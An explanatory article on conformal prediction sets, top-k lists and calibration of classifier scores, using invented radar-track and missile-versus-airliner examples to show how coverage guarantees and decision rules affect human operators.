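# Prediction sets and ranked candidate lists instead of single classifier labels

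## Single labels, ranked lists and prediction sets

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar track, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which give a score to every class on the list. A display can show only the highest-scoring class, or it can show a top-k list, which contains the k classes with the highest scores and has the same k for every input. It can also show a prediction set, a group of candidate classes whose number varies from input to input and is usually larger when the classifier is less certain. The choice matters when a machine narrows the options and a person decides, as a doctor does with a photograph of a patient's skin, or an air-defence crew with an unidentified aircraft.

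*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) credits set-valued predictors, which can answer with several classes, to a 1993 paper by Grycko. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled cases to build sets that contain the true class at a chosen rate. According to *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025), it came out of work by Gammerman, Vovk and their research team in the 1990s.

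### One air track, four displays

In an invented example, a radar tracks two aircraft, and a classifier scores each against four classes. On the hard track, it gives fighter 0.55, airliner 0.25, helicopter 0.12 and drone 0.08. On the easy track, it gives fighter 0.96, airliner 0.02, helicopter 0.01 and drone 0.01. An operator would see the following.

| Display | Hard track | Easy track |
|---|---|---|
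| Single label | fighter | fighter |
| Single label with score | fighter, 0.55 | fighter, 0.96 |
| Top-2 list | fighter, airliner | fighter, airliner |
| Prediction set | fighter, airliner, helicopter | fighter |

The set in the last row contains every class that scores above 0.10. This cut-off is also invented; conformal prediction would compute it from the held-out cases.

With a single label, the two tracks look identical, and the crew can't see that the classifier gave an airliner a quarter of the total score on the hard track. Adding the label's score distinguishes the tracks, but it doesn't show whether the other 0.45 went to a civilian aircraft or to another military type, which the crew would badly want to know.

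The top-2 list names the runner-up, but it is the same list for both tracks. On the easy track, it shows the operator an airliner that scored only 0.02. On the hard track, it leaves out the helicopter. This is why Cresswell and colleagues say that top-k lists offer alternatives without quantifying uncertainty. A designer can measure afterwards how often a top-k list contains the true class, but cannot set that rate in advance, because only k can be adjusted. Fixed-length lists can also be longer than necessary. In Cresswell and colleagues' study, for photographs of 20 kinds of everyday object, the top-3 list contained the true class 95.0% of the time, while conformal sets contained it 94.1% of the time with an average of 1.68 classes.

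The size of a prediction set varies with difficulty. On the easy track the set is a singleton, meaning it contains exactly one class. On the hard track it is longer, which is a warning that the classification is uncertain. The operator can also see from the set which classes still need to be distinguished. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a patient whose set is "disease B or disease D", where the doctor can order the tests that distinguish those two. A crew with fighter, airliner and helicopter on the screen might look first at the track's speed, which could rule out the helicopter.

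Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a prediction set gives no measure of how credible each item in it is, and the person has to find some strategy for choosing. Scores of 0.34, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.02 would produce the same three-class set as the hard track, though in that case the three classes score almost equally. Shafer and Vovk (2008) point out in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that a set containing every possible label is certain to be correct but uninformative, and that the method can also produce an empty set, which is certain to be wrong.

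An older way to handle doubtful cases is to let the classifier give no answer. *Set-valued classification* (2021), an overview of the field, cites work by Chow from 1957 and 1970 for this "reject option" and treats it as a restricted kind of prediction set. An answer corresponds to a set containing one class, and a rejection corresponds to either an empty set or a set of several classes. For the hard track, the crew would see something like "no classification". This doesn't overstate the classifier's certainty, but it leaves out that the airliner is a serious candidate and the drone a much weaker one.

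An obvious repair is to print the scores beside the members of the set. Whether that helps depends on what the scores are worth.

### What a score of 0.55 means

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw number per class, which engineers call a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to 1:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

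Logits of 2.00, 1.21, 0.48 and 0.07, for instance, give the hard track's 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. This calculation doesn't take into account how often such tracks turn out to be fighters. Hullman and colleagues call softmax values pseudo-probabilities because they have the right range, but normalising them does not make them match how often each class is correct. The scores also have to sum to 1 over the classes on the list, so if the object is a weather balloon and the list has no balloons on it, one of the four classes still comes first.

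A calibrated probability is one that matches how often the event occurs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, if $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ its score and $Y$ the true class, perfect calibration requires

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

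This definition covers only the top class. Hullman and colleagues use a stricter one that covers every class, so any class given a probability of 0.25 should be the true class a quarter of the time. An operator weighing "airliner, 0.25" against "fighter, 0.55" needs probabilities that meet the stricter definition.

Researchers commonly use the expected calibration error to measure how far a model is from perfect calibration. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it. An error of 0.09 means confidence and accuracy differ by about nine percentage points on average.

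Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They offered an explanation based on the training objective, without claiming to have proved causation. Training rewards a high score on the true class. Once a network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can improve the objective only by raising those scores further, say from 0.9 to 0.99, and a large network has the capacity to do so. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities were getting worse.

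That finding is nine years old and no longer holds for every model. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, and found them underconfident on familiar data. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an error of only 0.038. So a displayed confidence of 0.55 may be too high or too low, and the operator can't tell which without knowing the model. Sensor classifiers can still be overconfident, as one was on all four datasets in *MUSE* (2026), a study of sensing with millimetre-wave radio signals.

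Temperature scaling is a correction that takes little computation. Engineers divide all the logits by a single number T, which they fit on held-out data, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the hard track's scores become roughly 0.40, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.15. The order of the classes never changes, so the single label and the top-2 list stay the same, but the scores now give much weaker support for "fighter". The correction works well on familiar data. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 and cut the errors in *MUSE* by 45–70%.

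Correcting a model's confidence works much less well when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that corrupted or unusual images generally raise a model's confidence relative to its accuracy, and that the corrections could do harm under severe corruption. For a model called EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the second-highest level of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested Earth-observation models, fitted the temperature on clean images and then added cloud; one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed mathematically that a very common type of network almost always gives high confidence on inputs unlike anything in its training data. The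 confidence shown beside a label is therefore least trustworthy for unfamiliar aircraft or in bad weather, when a crew would rely on it most.

### Type, allegiance and engagement

The label "fighter" identifies an object's type. Air defence then requires deciding whether the object is friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether to engage it. A classifier trained on aircraft types provides evidence only about the type, even if its scores are perfectly calibrated.

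Suppose that the hard track's scores are calibrated, and that nine in ten fighters producing tracks like this one are friendly. The probability that the track is a hostile fighter is then 0.55 × 0.1, or 0.055. Fighter is still the likeliest type, but an airliner, at 0.25, is more than four times as likely as a hostile fighter. If only one in ten of the fighters were friendly, the probability of a hostile fighter would rise to about 0.5, even though the classifier's output would be the same.

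American doctrine keeps the questions apart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) defines identification as determining the friendly or hostile character of an unknown contact. Crews can do this by positive means, such as visual recognition or the coded replies of a friendly aircraft's transponder, or by procedure, for instance by checking whether the aircraft keeps to agreed routes and altitudes. Combat identification is the wider process of characterising a detected object accurately enough "to support an engagement decision". (A 2023 reissue replaced "attaining" with "achieving" in that definition, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*.)

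The decision to engage a track is a further step after identifying it and requires its own permissions. One commander may have authority to assign an identity to a track, another to order a unit to prepare to engage it, and a third to order the engagement. Permission to prepare does not include permission to fire, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the engagement decision as separate even when one unit holds both permissions. Some weapon systems, including Patriot batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system, can assign identities automatically. According to the doctrine, this saves time and work in a crowded sky, but its risks include mistaken identity, friendly fire and the engagement of civilians.

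Type is sometimes a clue to allegiance, but a weak one where both sides use the same equipment. *AIRLAND BATTLE*, a US Army newsletter of lessons learned, told air-defence units that soldiers would have to separate friend from foe by more than a machine's manufacturer or silhouette. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's standard for military map symbols, *MIL-STD-2525D*, builds each symbol from parts, including an icon for type and a frame around it for allegiance. The older *MIL-STD-2525C*, in which the colour inside the frame also shows allegiance, has a table showing the same civilian aircraft as friend, neutral, unknown and hostile. Displaying a classifier's "fighter" label in the colour for hostile tracks would treat evidence about type as evidence about allegiance. Prediction sets can be misused in the same way, since sets that contain the true type 90% of the time give no such guarantee about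 allegiance.

### How researchers judge a display

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the person's final answer is correct. Response time is the time from when the case appears to when the person enters an answer. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, participants could take as long as they liked, though their pay was mostly fixed, which gave them a reason to be quick. Response times measured this way show how long people choose to take, not how well they do against a deadline.

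The other measures concern how people use the machine's output. The adoption rate is the share of decisions in which the person picks an answer that the display offered. Over-reliance means following the output when it is wrong and the person could have done better without it. Under-reliance means setting the output aside when it is right and would have helped. Bellotti and Zhao warn that people may come to rely on AI too much or may irrationally underrate its value.

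Suppose a crew classifies 100 tracks with prediction sets on the screen and may also answer outside the set. The set contains the true class on 90 tracks. The crew picks from the set on 88 of these and is correct on 76. It answers outside the set on the other 2 and is wrong both times. On the 10 tracks where the set lacks the true class, the crew picks from the set on 7, and answers outside it and is correct on 2 of the other 3. Its accuracy is 78%, and its adoption rate, the share of tracks on which it picks from the set, is 95%.

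The 2 wrong departures are under-reliance. The 7 bad adoptions are over-reliance only where the crew would have been right unaided, which an experimenter can't know without also recording unaided answers, either from the same people beforehand or from a comparison group. The 12 errors inside a correct set fit neither term, because the crew trusted a correct display and still chose the wrong member of the set. A single label cannot cause that kind of error. The adoption rate is not very informative on its own, because longer lists raise it automatically, and a display that always listed all four classes would score 100%.

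Hullman and colleagues object that accuracy scores a decision by its outcome, so a person who sensibly picks the most likely class is marked wrong whenever a less likely one is true. Accuracy also counts every error the same. On the hard track, mistaking a helicopter for a drone lowers accuracy as much as mistaking an airliner for a fighter, but only the second error might lead to a missile being fired at passengers.

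## Theory: how conformal prediction builds a set and what it guarantees

The cut-off of 0.10 that put three classes on the hard track's display was arbitrary, and nothing guarantees how often sets built with it contain the true class. Conformal prediction computes the cut-off from the held-out labelled cases, called the calibration set. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) sets out the procedure in a form that works with any classifier.

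### From calibration cases to a cut-off

The designer first chooses an error rate, $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sets should contain the true class at least 90% of the time. For each calibration case, the designer then takes 1 minus the softmax score of the true class:

$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Researchers call this number a nonconformity score. It is high when the classifier gave little support to the true class. If a calibration track was a helicopter and the classifier gave "helicopter" 0.70, the nonconformity score is 0.30, no matter how the classifier divided the rest among the other classes.

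The designer sorts the $n$ nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and takes the $k$-th as the threshold $\hat{q}$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every class whose softmax score is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

Suppose a designer has 19 calibration tracks whose nonconformity scores, in increasing order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.24, 0.30, 0.38, 0.47, 0.58, 0.71, 0.85 and 0.93. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 20 × 0.9, or 18. The 18th smallest score is 0.85, so a class needs a softmax score of at least 0.15 to enter a set. The table applies this threshold to the two earlier tracks and a third, ambiguous one.

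| Track | Fighter | Airliner | Helicopter | Drone | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | fighter |
| Hard | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | fighter, airliner |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | all four |

The helicopter, at 0.12, is no longer in the hard track's set. A more cautious designer could choose $\alpha = 0.05$. Then $k$ is 19, the threshold is 0.93, the cut-off falls to 0.07, and the hard track's set contains all four classes.

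Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, explain an equivalent way to decide which classes enter the set, using p-values. Suppose the hard track is a helicopter. Its nonconformity score would be 0.88, and only one of the 19 calibration tracks has a score that high. Counting the new track itself, that makes 2 cases out of 20, a p-value of 0.10. A class enters the set only if its p-value is greater than $\alpha$, so the helicopter stays out. The airliner's count is 3 out of 20, or 0.15, so it gets in. Leaving out the helicopter means that a helicopter with a nonconformity score this high would be among the strangest tenth of cases, not that the track has a 10% chance of being a helicopter, which would also depend on how many helicopters are flying.

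### Why the true class is in the set 90% of the time

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next. Calibration tracks recorded in peacetime may well not be exchangeable with new tracks recorded in a war.

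The new track's true class is not yet known, but it has a nonconformity score, as does the true class of each of the 19 calibration cases. If the 20 cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ranked from smallest to largest. The set contains the true class whenever the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the 18 lowest of the 20, so the probability is 18/20, or 90%.

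With $n$ calibration cases, the same argument gives a probability of $k/(n+1)$. Because $k$ involves rounding up, this can be slightly more than the target:

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Here $C(X)$ is the set for input $X$ and $Y$ is the true class. The lower limit holds even with ties, but the upper limit requires that there are none. With 18 calibration tracks instead of 19, $k$ would still be 18, and coverage would be 18/19, or 94.7%.

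The argument holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or its softmax scores are uncalibrated. An overconfident classifier gives very low scores to the true class when it is wrong, which raises the threshold and lets more classes into the set. However, the classifier must not have trained on the calibration cases. If it had, it would tend to score them better than new cases, and the new case would no longer be equally likely to take every place in the ranking.

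A poor classifier still produces valid sets, but they are less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random sample of the classes, large enough to reach the target coverage. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) show a milder case in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*. They tested the image classifier ResNet-152 on ImageNet and on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of images in the same classes, and calibrated separately for each. Accuracy fell from 78.3% on ImageNet to 67.0% on ImageNet-V2. Coverage was 90% on both, but the average set grew from 2.11 classes to 5.69.

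### Coverage of a top-k list

The 19 calibration tracks can also be used to measure the coverage of a top-k list. Suppose the true class comes first on 16 of them, is in the top two on 17 and is in the top three on 18. The measured coverage is then 84.2% for k = 1, 89.5% for k = 2 and 94.7% for k = 3. Someone who wants at least 90% has to show three classes on every track, including the easy one.

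Angelopoulos and colleagues could get exactly 90% coverage from fixed-length lists only by mixing two lengths, giving some images one class fewer than others. To make a fair comparison, Cresswell and colleagues instead adjusted the conformal sets to match the lists. They measured the error rate of top-3 lists on calibration data, which was 6.5% for the photographs of everyday objects, and used that rate as $\alpha$.

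### Adaptive sets and their penalty for length

Applying one softmax cut-off to every input can make the sets for hard inputs too small, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.15, a track that scores 0.58 for fighter and 0.14 for each of the other three classes gets a set containing only "fighter". On the screen this looks the same as the easy track's set, though it would be wrong 42% of the time. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) raised this objection in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* and proposed a method now known as adaptive prediction sets, or APS.

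APS adds classes in descending order of softmax score until the scores add up to a limit. If the classifier's probabilities were correct, the limit for 90% coverage would be 0.90. A real classifier's probabilities are only approximate, so the designer calibrates the limit. The nonconformity score of a calibration case is the sum of the softmax scores from the top class down to the true class, and the limit is again the $k$-th smallest of these sums. The guarantee still holds because the argument about places works for any scoring rule that the designer fixes beforehand.

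Suppose calibration gives a limit of 0.91. On the hard track, the running total goes 0.55, 0.80, 0.92, so the set is fighter, airliner and helicopter. The easy track still gets "fighter" alone, since 0.96 is over the limit. The track with 0.58 for fighter now gets all four classes.

In simulations with ten classes, Romano and colleagues gave several methods the true probabilities and checked coverage in the region of inputs where it was lowest. APS met its 90% target, while the alternatives, including the single cut-off, fell well short. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data, and APS only approximates it when the probabilities are estimated.

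Their original version also randomly decides whether the last class stays in the set, which keeps coverage from exceeding the target. Two identical tracks could then produce different sets, which would be hard to explain to a crew. Angelopoulos and Bates say practitioners usually ignore the randomisation.

APS produces large sets when there are many classes. Far down a list of a thousand classes, the scores are tiny and their order is mostly random. When the true class is in that tail, its running total is close to 1, and enough such cases raise the limit for every input. For ResNet-152 on ImageNet, APS sets averaged 10.4 classes at 90% coverage, while the fixed-length lists averaged 2.63.

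Angelopoulos and colleagues corrected this with regularized adaptive prediction sets, or RAPS, which penalise classes far down the ranking. If the true class $y$ has rank $r$, and $\hat{p}_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest softmax score, the nonconformity score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \hat{p}_{(j)}(x) + \lambda \cdot \max(r - k_{\text{reg}},\, 0)$$

With $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$, the sixth class gets a penalty of $\lambda$, the seventh $2\lambda$, and so on. The penalty reduced the average set size to 2.11 classes. The paper also proves that, with $\lambda = 1$ and a low enough $k_{\text{reg}}$, a RAPS set contains only classes from the shortest top-k list that reaches the target on the calibration set.

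The penalty affects which sets are reliable. Without it, sets of more than 100 classes contained the true class 97% of the time, against 88% for sets of at most one class. With $\lambda = 0.1$, sets of seven to ten classes contained it only 71% of the time, although coverage over all images was still 90%. A person would probably read a long set as cautious, but with this penalty long sets were the most likely to be wrong. Lighter penalties, between 0.001 and 0.01, gave more even results. With four classes of aircraft, there is hardly any tail to penalise, but the strength of the penalty would matter in a system that distinguishes hundreds of vehicle types.

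### What the 90% refers to

The 90% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the new track, not the probability that the set now on the screen is right. Shafer and Vovk explain that someone using a 95% procedure could safely offer odds of 19 to 1 that the next set will be right before seeing any of the cases, but might want to withdraw the offer after seeing the set.

The ambiguous track's four-class set, for example, must be right if the object is on the list. Such sets count towards the average, so if a quarter of all tracks produced them, the remaining sets would need to be right only 86.7% of the time for overall coverage to be 90%. According to Hullman and colleagues, some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

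The average also runs over the calibration sets that the designer might have happened to collect. Once a particular calibration set is fixed, long-run coverage is some definite number, which may be above or below the target. Angelopoulos and Bates give its distribution, which Vovk derived for scores without ties:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n + 1 - l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$$

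For 19 calibration tracks and $\alpha = 0.1$, long-run coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is 0.90, but there is about an 8% chance that the designer's calibration set gives coverage below 80%. With 1,000 cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest a calibration set of about this size for most purposes.

### The missing airliners

Even with a very large calibration set, the guarantee covers only marginal coverage, the rate over all cases together. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, write it as a weighted average of the coverage of each class, where the weight $p(y)$ is the share of cases that belong to class $y$:

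$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) = \sum_{y} p(y)\, \mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y)$$

A rare class has little effect on marginal coverage. Suppose that one track in 50 is an airliner, and that every airliner's set omits "airliner". Out of 1,000 tracks, 20 are airliners and all 20 sets are wrong. Marginal coverage is still 95% if the sets are right on 950 of the other 980 tracks, and 98% if they are right on all 980. A crew relying on the displayed 95% would have no warning that the sets always omit the class it most needs to avoid shooting at.

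Class-conditional coverage is coverage computed separately for each true class, and a designer can guarantee it by calibrating each class separately. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) credits this approach to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The designer takes only the airliners in the calibration set, sorts their nonconformity scores and finds a threshold for "airliner", then does the same for every other class. When a new track arrives, the system compares the classifier's score for each class with that class's own cut-off. If airliners tend to get low scores for "airliner", the cut-off might be 0.03, and the sets for many fighters would then include "airliner" too.

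*A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026), a preprint on drug discovery, compared the two approaches on four two-class collections of molecules, with a target of 90%. The results below are averages over ten random splits of the data.

| What the classifier predicts | Share of cases in the rarer class | Rarer class's coverage, one threshold | Rarer class's coverage, own threshold | Average set size, before and after |
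|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking of an enzyme | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23, 1.23 |
| Passage from blood to brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05, 1.26 |
| A cellular stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12, 1.49 |
| Failure in clinical trials for toxicity | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99, 1.75 |

The last row is close to the airliner example. Its percentages are rough, because each split had only about 28 toxic compounds to test, but a fall from 90% to 4.2% is far too large to be noise. Separate thresholds restored coverage, but the average set size was 1.75. With only two classes, this means that at least three-quarters of the sets contained both and ruled nothing out. Poor calibration of the softmax scores doesn't seem to explain the low coverage, because the classifiers that the preprint compared had calibration errors of only about 0.04 to 0.10 on the blood-to-brain task.

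Class-conditional coverage guarantees that at least 90% of all airliners will have "airliner" in their sets, but a crew that sees a set without "airliner" wants to know how likely the track is to be an airliner anyway. That probability also depends on how common airliners are. Suppose that 10% of airliners' sets omit "airliner", as do 80% of the sets for other aircraft. If one track in 50 is an airliner, then 1,000 tracks produce 786 sets without "airliner", and 2 of those tracks are airliners. Near a busy civil airport, where half the tracks might be airliners, 1,000 tracks would produce 450 such sets, and 50 of them, or one in nine, would belong to airliners.

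### How many cases each class needs

Separate thresholds need enough calibration cases in every class. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, so it exists only if $k$ is no larger than the number of cases. For a class with $n_y$ cases, this requires

$$n_y \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

The minimum number of cases for each class is 9 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 99 at $\alpha = 0.01$, and 999 at $\alpha = 0.001$. A class with fewer cases gets an infinite threshold, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains, so it appears in every set regardless of its score. The guarantee still holds, but the presence of that class in a set gives the crew no information. For 40 types of aircraft at $\alpha = 0.01$, a designer would need at least 3,960 labelled cases on top of those used for training.

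The threshold is also unreliable when a class has only the minimum number of calibration cases. With exactly 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold is the highest of the 99 scores, so one mislabelled or unusual track can set it. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) notes that actual coverage varies more when a class has few calibration cases. With 99 cases, the Beta distribution gives a 37% chance that the class's long-run coverage is below 99%, and about a 5% chance that it is below 97%.

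### When most classes are rare

Many real collections can't meet even the lower minimum of 9. They are long-tailed, with a few common classes supplying most of the cases and many rare classes having only a handful each. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, report that the median class has three held-out images in Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of plant photographs, and two in iNaturalist-2018, which covers a wider range of species. Most of the rare classes' images have gone into training.

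Ding and colleagues looked for a compromise between one threshold for all classes and a separate threshold for each. Their main proposal, prevalence-adjusted softmax (PAS), divides each class's softmax score by that class's share of the training data. Suppose the training tracks were 70% fighters, 18% helicopters, 10% drones and 2% airliners. On the hard track, the ratio for fighter is 0.55 divided by 0.70, or 0.79. The ratios for the other classes are 0.67 for helicopter, 0.80 for drone and 12.5 for airliner, so airliner is now the first class to enter the set. Conformal calibration then finds a single threshold for these ratios in the usual way.

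Given the true probabilities, PAS achieves the highest possible macro-coverage for its average set size. Macro-coverage is the plain average of the classes' coverage rates, so airliners count as much as fighters. The results for Pl@ntNet's 1,081 species, at a marginal coverage target of 90%, were as follows.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
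| Separate thresholds | 780 | 0 |
| PAS | 2.57 | 180 |

A list of 780 plants is too long to be useful. PAS adds one species to the average list and more than halves the number of badly covered species, but 180 remain, and its guarantee is still only marginal. A weighted version lets the designer favour chosen classes. Ding and colleagues used it to raise coverage for 33 species at risk of extinction, with slightly larger sets and no discernible loss for the other species. A designer could give the same extra weight to airliners, but this wouldn't guarantee their coverage either.

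The other method takes a weighted average of each class's own threshold and the threshold shared by all classes. With 99% of the weight on the class's own threshold, the average set on Pl@ntNet shrank from 780 species to 7.6. The method's proven marginal coverage is 80% rather than 90%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

Setting a threshold is harder still for a class with no calibration cases. Octadion and colleagues estimate the threshold from the classifier's own weights, which show how closely a class resembles its neighbours. They fit the relation between weights and thresholds using classes that have calibration cases, then apply it to those that don't. On ImageNet classes whose calibration images they had removed, coverage of the worst class rose by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0) at the same average set size. There was no gain on iNaturalist-2018.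 The guarantee is again only marginal, and it applies to the classes with calibration cases.

Rare classes also make it hard to check whether any of these methods has worked. Octadion and colleagues found that with fewer than about 35 test cases per class, even thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test labels could not show an improvement in the worst class. In Pl@ntNet, 69% of species have fewer than 10 test images, so the figure for any single rare species is unreliable. Ding and colleagues repeated their analysis on a reduced collection with 100 test images per species and found similar overall results. Having only five test tracks of a rare aircraft would be worse. The probability that exactly four of the five sets contain the right class is 33% if true coverage is 90% and 26% if it is 60%, so that result would hardly distinguish the two.

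## Theory: how a person should act on a set

Suppose a set has the promised coverage and lists two classes, missile and airliner. A ship's crew then knows that the track is probably one or the other, but it still has to decide whether to fire, and the set doesn't define how to choose between its members. Hullman and colleagues argue that a rational decision-maker could use a calibrated probability to make this choice, provided they know how bad each mistake would be.

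### A missile or an airliner

The losses in the table below are invented. In this example, every missile is hostile and every airliner is civilian, so a track's type determines its allegiance. The crew can engage the track, hold fire, or query it, for instance by calling it on the radio. Querying a missile carries a loss because the missile gets closer while the crew waits. The losses for a query include the results of whatever the crew does afterwards.

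| Action | Loss if missile | Loss if airliner | Worst loss | Expected loss if missile has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engage | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Hold | 50 | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| Query | 10 | 2 | 10 | 9.2 |

A crew that has only the set can follow the worst-case rule and choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. That action is to query, or to hold if there is no time to query.

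A crew that also has a calibrated probability $p$ that the track is a missile can compare expected losses:

$$\text{engage: } 100(1-p) \qquad \text{hold: } 50p \qquad \text{query: } 10p + 2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.9$, querying is again the best choice, with an expected loss of 9.2. Without time to query, the crew should engage, since an expected loss of 10 is much less than 45. The worst-case and expected-loss rules therefore agree when the crew has time to query and disagree when it doesn't.

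If the crew cannot query, engaging has a lower expected loss than holding whenever $p$ is above two thirds. When a query is possible, it is the best choice for any probability between about 0.05 and 0.91, so over most of the range a crew with enough time would do the same thing under either rule. Querying reduces expected loss the most when $p$ is near two thirds, where the expected loss is about 7 for querying and about 33 for either engaging or holding.

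### What the probability adds

The expected-loss rule suits a risk-neutral decision-maker, someone who wants the lowest average loss over many decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) restates a known result about such people. If forecasts are calibrated, acting as though they were the true probabilities does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only the forecasts.

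This result doesn't require the forecasts to be informative. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out that a predictor which ignores its input and always reports the overall frequencies is calibrated. If 90 of every 100 tracks are missiles, a display showing "missile, 0.9" for every track is calibrated. A crew with no time to query would then fire at all 100 tracks, including the 10 airliners, for a total loss of 1,000. Holding fire every time would bring a loss of 4,500, so firing is the best policy for a crew with only that display. A classifier that could distinguish some of the airliners from missiles would allow a much better policy.

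The set {missile, airliner} is compatible with a missile probability of either 0.9 or 0.3. At 0.3, the expected loss is 70 for engaging and 15 for holding, so a crew without time to query should hold. A crew following a rule that uses only the set must act the same way in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them. Hullman and colleagues therefore find no single best rule for how a risk-neutral person should act on a set.

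### Four strategies for using a set

Hullman and colleagues consider several strategies a person might use instead. One is to form a judgment first and then check it against the set. An operator who thinks the track is an airliner would keep that view if "airliner" is in the set and reconsider if it isn't.

How much she should reconsider depends on her own accuracy as well as the set's coverage. Suppose she is right on 80 of 100 tracks unaided, the sets contain the true class on 90, and her errors are unrelated to the sets' errors. Then on 8 tracks she is right but the set omits her answer. If the sets also omit half of her 20 wrong answers, she is right on 8 of the 18 tracks where her answer is missing. A missing answer is therefore a good reason to look again, but hardly one to drop the answer automatically. Finding her answer in a long set is weak support, since long sets contain many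 wrong answers.

She could also choose only from the set, using her own knowledge to pick among its members. This helps when the set removes wrong answers that she would otherwise have picked. But her accuracy can't exceed the coverage of the sets, so an operator who is right 95% of the time unaided would be less accurate if she chose only from sets with 90% coverage.

Another strategy is to treat the members as equally likely. For {missile, airliner}, each has a probability of 0.5. The expected losses are then 50 for engaging, 25 for holding and 6 for querying, so the crew would query, or hold if it had no time. But the result depends on how the designer divided the classes. If the list had three types of missile instead of one, and all three were in the set with the airliner, missiles would have a combined probability of 0.75. The expected losses would then be 25 for engaging, 37.5 for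 holding and 8 for querying. A crew with no time to query would now fire instead of holding, even though the track was the same.

The remaining strategy is to guard against the worst member of the set, as in the worst-case rule above. It needs no probabilities, but it gives an unlikely member as much influence as a likely one.

The rule also doesn't always lead to holding fire. Suppose the ship has a large crew, and the loss from holding fire on a missile is 150 instead of 50. With no time to query, the worst loss is 100 for engaging and 150 for holding, so a person following the rule would engage. They would do so even if the track had a 94% chance of being an airliner, because a set that must contain the true class with 95% probability would still have to include "missile". The expected losses would then be 94 for engaging and 9 for holding.

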